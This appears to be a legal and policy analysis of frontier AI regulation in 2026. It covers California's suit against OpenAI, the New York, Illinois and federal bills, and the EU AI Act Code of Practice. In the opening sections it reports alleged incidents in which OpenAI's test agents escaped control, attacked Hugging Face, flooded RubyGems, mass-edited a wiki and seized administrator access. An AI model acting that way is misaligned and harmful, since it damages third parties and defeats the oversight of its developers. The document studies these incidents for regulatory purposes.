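Even if the critics are right, much of the evidence came from the attack itself, so it better supports a duty to stop after the attack than a duty to stop before it. The critics have a stronger argument about the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at the next level down, High, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as a model at that level. Neither argument leads directly to a penalty under SB 53, because OpenAI had by then designated a different, vaguer document as its framework under that law.

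### What the state alleges

Bonta's office had been preparing for cases like this. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued about seven weeks later.

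The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it puts in released models, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It therefore argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and not the work of a rogue machine.

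The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of the incidents in the complaint happened before the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that in May and June, agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

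The last main allegation is obstruction. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, while refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A state needs those details if it checks companies only after they release their models.

### What an unfair competition claim requires

California's unfair competition law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Despite its name, it protects consumers and the public as well as rival businesses. Each of the three adjectives supports a separate kind of claim:

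- **Unlawful.** The state shows that a business practice broke some other law, and the unfair competition law supplies the remedy. The Institute for Law & AI expects California to enforce its law on disclosing AI training data in this way, because that law has no enforcement provision of its own.
- **Fraudulent.** The state shows that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It need not prove that the company intended this or that anyone relied on the statements.
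- **Unfair.** This is the vaguest of the three. Courts have weighed the harm of a practice against its benefits, or asked whether it offends an established public policy.

The allegation about safety assurances fits the second kind of claim. Breaking an internal policy isn't illegal in itself, but it can make a public statement about that policy deceptive. The state might be able to use the Preparedness Framework against OpenAI even though SB 53 doesn't make the framework binding. The state would also avoid the good-faith exception in SB 53's own ban on misleading statements.

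The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. A claim of unlawful conduct could in principle be based on a violation of SB 53, but the state would then have to prove that violation. That would be difficult to do for the attack itself, for the reasons above.

### What a public nuisance claim requires

A public nuisance substantially and unreasonably interferes with health, safety or the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual example is a factory whose fumes drift over a neighborhood. A court can order whoever created the nuisance to stop it and sometimes to pay for cleaning it up. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. They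 eventually agreed to pay $305 million.

Business groups object to using nuisance law against companies that merely make and sell lawful products. In January 2026 an appeals court declined to immediately review a trial judge's decision to let such a claim proceed, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*. The Chamber, which opposes such claims, had asked for the review. The legal question remains open. Florida's suit against OpenAI in June also treats ChatGPT as a public nuisance, an approach that The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls unusual.

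Bonta's claim is closer to the factory example, because it concerns what OpenAI did in its own tests rather than what customers did with a product. Causation should also be easier to prove, because no criminal stood between the company and the victim, and Hugging Face has logs of the attack.

The state may find it harder to show that OpenAI interfered with the public rather than with a few companies. The suspension at RubyGems helps its case because it affected anyone who wanted to register. In its complaint, the state also warns that agents could interfere with power grids and hospital systems (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). A judge would have to decide whether that threat is real enough to justify an order now.

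### Penalties and court orders

| | SB 53 | Unfair competition law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | One of four listed violations | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | None |
| Other money | None | Return of money taken from victims, or surrender of profits | The cost of removing the nuisance |
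| Orders to change conduct | None in the penalty section | Yes | Yes |

The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, and at most $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. Courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of deceptive statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The number of people who received OpenAI's safety assurances might therefore matter more than the number of attacks.

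The court orders could matter more than the money. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A judge could, for example, forbid certain tests until OpenAI had better isolation and monitoring. For those tests, the order would work much like a licensing requirement, with a judge in place of an expert agency. The judge would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and SB 53 gives no guidance on that.

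Neither law is designed to compensate Hugging Face for its losses. The company would have to bring its own suit, probably for negligence, to recover damages.

### Why the state used older law

The gaps in SB 53 probably explain the choice. Under that law, the state would have had a weak case and could have sought only fines. Bonta argued at a press conference that new technology doesn't exempt its makers from ordinary rules. Barmann quotes him comparing OpenAI to the maker of a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

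OpenAI could answer that the Legislature has already decided how to regulate frontier developers and chose not to cover most incidents during testing. California's supreme court limited that kind of defense in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). A court may not punish a practice as unfair competition if the Legislature has clearly permitted it, but failing to prohibit a practice doesn't count as permitting it. SB 53 doesn't appear to permit unsafe testing, so the older law can still apply.

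Older law is less predictable for developers, though. A company can read SB 53 and work out fairly well what it has to file, but it can't easily predict what a court will call unfair or unreasonable, and it may find out only after an accident.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

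The first point is partly true. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Four nonprofit groups have also prepared a broader complaint under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12, asks only for court orders. Unlike SB 53's penalty section, the unfair competition law allows private suits, but the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. That may be a serious obstacle for advocacy groups.

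Common industry practice is a limited defense, as the tugboat decision of 1932 illustrates for negligence. The nonprofit evaluator METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court could conclude that the whole industry is careless. The practice of other laboratories also doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own.

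Pusateri's point about openness is harder to assess. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications, including the October disclosure about disabled monitoring. If voluntary disclosures mainly help prosecutors, other companies may publish less. But OpenAI could have disclosed selected incidents and still withheld the rest from the state, as Bonta alleges.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling in the case had been reported by then.

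### OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53

Three months before the suit, OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information", according to The Next Web.

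That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not several other incidents in the complaint. Flooding RubyGems with packages disrupts a service but may not expose anything confidential. Agents that take over OpenAI's own systems have not attacked a third party, but their takeover could be an important warning that the company is losing control.

Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked parts of OpenAI's account of its record on SB 53 but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

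Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, argued that the new duties could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. He says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that monitoring staff, technology and review committees all slow development. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A year earlier it had told Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't.

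The size of that burden depends on who would have to comply. If the duty applied only to large frontier developers, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and Kimura's objection would be much weaker. But a small company's agents can attack outsiders too, so a revenue exemption would leave some of the danger unaddressed. Kimura accepted that the rules might both favor OpenAI and be necessary.

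OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

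## New York, Illinois and Congress add supervisors and auditors

California's SB 53 does not provide for inspectors or auditors to check a developer's account of its own safety work. New York has since created an office to supervise developers, and Illinois will require them to hire auditors. A bill in Congress would go further by having licensed outsiders judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

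### New York's lost bar on risky releases

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), let developers decide whether to release a model but prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention.

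The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction, even if no one had been hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies most of SB 53, including the duty to publish a framework and follow it.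 It removes the bar on unreasonably risky releases and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its section on violations no longer provides for injunctions.

Suppose the company in the Monday example decides it can accept one successful bypass in a week of testing, while the attorney general's experts think a serious attack is likely. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release on that ground alone. Under the enacted law, the attorney general needs a broken promise, a misleading statement, a missing document or an unreported incident. If the company's framework permits the release and the company describes it honestly, there may be none of these. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had defended the June text's bar on such releases in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal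 Standard* (2025) because the bar would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, listed the bar under "strict liability". That label is a little misleading, because the bar applied before any harm and depended on the size of the risk, like the release ban in SB 1047. Hochul's complaint had some basis, since a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but the amendments removed the bar instead of defining the term.

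New York also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The June text covered stolen weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, even without an injury, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. The enacted law uses California's short list of incidents, but gives developers 72 hours to report them, compared with California's 15 days.

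The enacted law is broader in other respects. It covers disasters with more than 50 victims instead of 100 or more. The June text also excluded most harm by human attackers unless the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" and the attack was its "probable consequence". The final version dropped both conditions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

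### What the new office can do

The supervisor is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. It will receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and it can pass them to the attorney general. It can also write rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more. Large developers must file statements about their ownership and contacts every two years and pay the office's costs.

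According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the office and the attorney general divide enforcement. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement, while the attorney general brings the cases that carry million-dollar penalties. The law doesn't give the office power to inspect a model, order an audit or delay a release.

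The original bill required developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement in an early amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office will therefore depend mostly on what developers send it, much as NHTSA depended on carmakers' reports. Its funding and rulemaking power should help it ask better questions, but it may have trouble detecting false answers.

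### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it into law as Public Act 104-0538 on July 6, 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from some lawsuits.

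Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows SB 53. The Act also requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that covers the developer's framework, transparency reports and public statements about catastrophic risk.

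If a company promised outside experts two weeks with a model and gave them three days, the auditor should report the deviation and the company's explanation. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the executives in charge of safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the result.

The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

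The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. No clause entitles officials to an unredacted report, though the drafters apparently expected them to obtain some, since the law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. A company could therefore withhold some of the most serious findings, such as a weakness in its security, by saying that disclosure would be dangerous.

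A developer commits a violation by skipping the audit, but not merely by receiving a critical report. The report may still show that the developer has broken its own framework, for which the attorney general can seek penalties.

### Whether the rules are any good

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, but the auditor checks only whether a company kept its promises and followed the law, not whether those promises were adequate.

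An auditor could check whether OpenAI had put in place each safeguard that its Preparedness Framework specifies, but would struggle to show that the company had departed from the vaguer document it uses for SB 53. To judge whether a company's precautions are strong enough, an assessor needs some standard other than the company's own rules.

Compliance audits can still expose false statements and skipped tests, which officials would otherwise learn about mainly from employees or accidents. But without a minimum standard, audits may add to the incentive SB 53 already gives companies to promise little.

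### The FRONTIER Act

Soon after President Trump's executive order of June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have every large frontier developer hire a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. The organization would check whether the developer was complying and whether its precautions were adequate.

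Obernolte introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Congress had not enacted it by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns compliance and adequacy to different reviewers and makes the duties depend on a company's size:

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None required |
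| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The yearly audit, plus an assessment of adequacy at least every six months |

The bill has a lower revenue threshold than SB 53, so it would cover some heavily funded start-ups that SB 53 treats as small, but not those with almost no revenue. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could stop companies from promising very little.

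Developers of every size would have to report a loss of control or unauthorized access to a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The licensed organization must judge whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions sufficient to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This would finally require an outsider to judge whether precautions are sufficient, but a developer could pass the test while omitting cheap ones.

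Suppose that a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and carries a 3% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected damage is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

The model passes because $5 billion is more than $1.5 billion. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected damage by $750 million. A developer that left it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. But the model already meets the bill's definition without the safeguard, so the organization would have no clear basis for demanding it.

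Under the bill, it also doesn't matter who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. A developer and its customers could gain most of the $5 billion while strangers suffer the disaster. The organization would also need estimates of probabilities that nobody can yet measure well, so a lot would depend on the methods the Commerce Department accepted when it issued the license.

The organization would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the organization another seven to give its opinion of the response. No clause automatically forbids the release of a model that fails, although the department's regulations might require corrections. Developers could also release new models between assessments, so even the largest would still decide when to release.

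### Auditors paid by the companies they check

A company that picks and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. This danger may be greater in AI than in accounting, because AI has only a few very large developers and losing one as a client could ruin an audit firm.

The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had long chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and three other economists, published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

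Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the audit's results. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for its compliance audits. These rules prevent crude bribery, but the developer still decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

The FRONTIER Act has stronger safeguards for assessments of adequacy:

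- An organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding.
- The government can order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like the spot checks in Gujarat.
- An organization can lose its license if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent these organizations are.

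The risk of losing its license gives an organization a reason to be strict, which partly offsets its wish to keep a client. But the developer still chooses the organization, and many of the people who know enough to assess frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

The bill also protects licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without such protection, but it means that a merely careless organization could lose its license without owing the victims anything.

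### Emergency orders and state law

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without warning if the danger left no time for one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed after new findings. Except for constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders.

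This would let the government veto a developer's decision without requiring approval for every release. But the bill defines the danger loosely, as any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A court might have to decide whether the disaster must be near or whether the risk only has to exist already.

The bill would make such orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, depending on the government's reasons for them.

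States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Because of the word "new", the clause may not cover laws already in force, but it seems aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. It has no expiry date, whereas the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

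The FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable laws in place, so California could probably still sue OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. A ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one New York dropped, also seems to fall outside the three subjects. States might therefore be unable to require an audit but still able to forbid a dangerous release.

### Who can sue, and for how much

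| | New York, June 2025 | New York, enacted | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Express power to seek an injunction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
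| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes | No |

All four texts allow penalties before anyone is hurt, because a company can break its rules or miss a filing without causing harm. None lets victims sue developers for breaking it, though victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims. Under Congress's bill, a suit by the U.S. attorney general would block or suspend state suits over the same violations, so a weakly pursued federal case could hold up a more determined state.

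None of the fines grows with a developer's size. For a model that earns $10 million a day, New York's original maximum of $30 million equals three days of revenue, and the $3 million maximum in the two enacted laws equals about seven hours. The federal fine would take a tenth of the model's revenue for as long as a single violation lasted. A company might be willing to pay that, but an injunction would be harder to treat as a business expense. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

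Illinois protects the same group of safety employees as SB 53 and lets them use the attorney general's hotline. It also amended its general whistleblower law to cover other employees who report violations in good faith. The Great American AI Act draft had whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act has none. State whistleblower protections appear to fall outside the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, so an engineer in Chicago might have protection that one in New York lacks.

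## The EU AI Act and providers' own assessment of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act also leaves the decision to release a model with its developer, which the Act calls the provider. SB 53 holds developers only to rules they write themselves, whereas the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider could follow its own rules fully and still break the law if the European Commission finds that those rules leave too much risk.

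### From notification to release

If the company in the Monday example wants to sell its new model in Europe, it must first work out whether the model carries systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can arise because the models reach so many users or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

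Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer operations, after considering criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data.

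The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that a company has to reserve computing power well before a large training run. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may therefore hear of a model months before its release.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The first drafts of SB 1047 had a similar exemption, but the developer's own determination was enough to obtain it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission judges the arguments, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission rejects them. This company's model is setting records at finding security flaws, so the company has little chance of persuading the Commission.

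Articles 53 and 54 mostly require paperwork. The company must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before releasing the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties that apply only to models with systemic risk. The provider must:

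- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

None of these duties requires the company to get anyone's approval, so it can still release the model on Monday. The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps to draw up.

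### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the Code's safety rules, and the Commission published them on July 10, 2025. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, its chairs called the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

The company first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risk. It must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

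The company then identifies the risks its model could pose. Everyone who signs the Code must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for other risks and describe how each could lead to harm.

The company then gathers evidence by testing the model, studying how an attack might unfold, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would and allow for the possibility that the model hides its abilities during tests.

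The company needs to define its own risk tiers to interpret the results. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. METR (2025) published a template framework with sample tiers. Its unacceptable tier for hacking covers models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on their own, but METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this wording and that developers can change it.

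The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

Under the fourth commitment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the company then decides whether to proceed with the model's development, release and use. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again.

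In the Monday example, testers got past the model's refusals once in a week of trying. If the company's framework requires a week without a successful bypass before releasing such a model, Monday is too early for the release. If the framework only requires refusals to stop most attempts, the company can probably go ahead, but it would still have to explain to the AI Office why that criterion keeps the risk acceptable.

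The company puts this explanation in a Model Report, which also describes the tests, the safeguards and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The company publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

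### Outside evaluators and incident reports

The company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One applies to a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. A company therefore couldn't use this exception for hacking risk if its model set a record on the hacking benchmarks. The first draft of SB 1047 had a similar shortcut for weaker models.

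The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. The exception is sensible while so few people can do this work, but a company that offered poor terms might also get no qualified applicants, so the AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

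After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

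The breach category doesn't require an injury. It seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 probably didn't oblige OpenAI to report.

### Who signed and who refused

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code by July 30, 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The AI company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

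A provider that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission has suggested that these providers compare their own measures with the Code and explain the gaps. It has also warned that it may send them more requests for information. The Code thus influences even providers that reject it, because it is the obvious standard for judging an alternative.

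Signing the Code of Practice doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider meets its duties. Only compliance with a European harmonised standard does, and providers can use the Code to show compliance until such a standard exists. But the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Whether providers should set their own limits

The most common objection to the Code is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much risk the public should bear. Two providers could each follow their own framework and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models, because their criteria differ. Before the Code was written, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

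CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose the level of risk they accept, but argues that they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release because they have to fix their criteria in advance. This does constrain providers, but probably less than CSET suggests, because they can update their frameworks. They have to justify the changes to the AI Office, but they don't need its approval.

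Letting providers make the first assessment is also practical, because they know their own models best. Koessler and her coauthors accepted that risk estimates are still unreliable. They advised companies to base most decisions on whether a model's capabilities cross set thresholds, and to use risk estimates to help choose those thresholds.

The Code's effect depends largely on how the AI Office applies the words "appropriate" and "acceptable". The Code requires appropriate tiers and a justification for them, so the AI Office can challenge a framework that permits too much. For example, if OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises only "appropriate" mitigations at the upper tiers, the AI Office could object that the Code requires a description of the safeguards for each tier. If it never objects, the European system will work much like SB 53 with more reporting.

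### What the AI Office can do

The Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, can step in before or after anyone is hurt. Its powers become more intrusive by degrees.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

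The rules for these evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for at least as much access as the provider's employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. When it appoints experts, it has to consider whether they have worked for the provider or a competitor during at least the previous 12 months. This makes the experts more independent than the auditors in Illinois, whom developers will hire themselves.

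Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. Providers can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest the European system comes to a veto before release. However, the AI Office may not receive the Model Report until release day, and the company does not have to wait for officials to read it. To stop the Monday release, the AI Office would have to learn of the danger earlier, from the notification, the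 framework or an informant.

It would also need enough people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 40 people worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Both figures are higher than the eight people at NHTSA who screened complaints about every car in America, but AI evaluations require scarcer skills.

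### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of T, the maximum is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
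| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Above it, the cap rises with turnover, unlike SB 53's flat $1 million.

The difference could change a company's decision. Suppose a provider with €50 billion in turnover could earn €110 million by releasing a model 11 days early and skipping part of an evaluation it had promised, and that it sees a 20% chance of a fine. To make the expected fine equal the gain, the Commission would have to impose

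€110 million / 0.2 = €550 million,

or 1.1% of turnover. That is well within the cap. Like the SB 53 example, the calculation overstates the gain, but it also assumes that the Commission would use more than a third of its maximum for a skipped evaluation. Fines have to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, so a first offender might pay far less.

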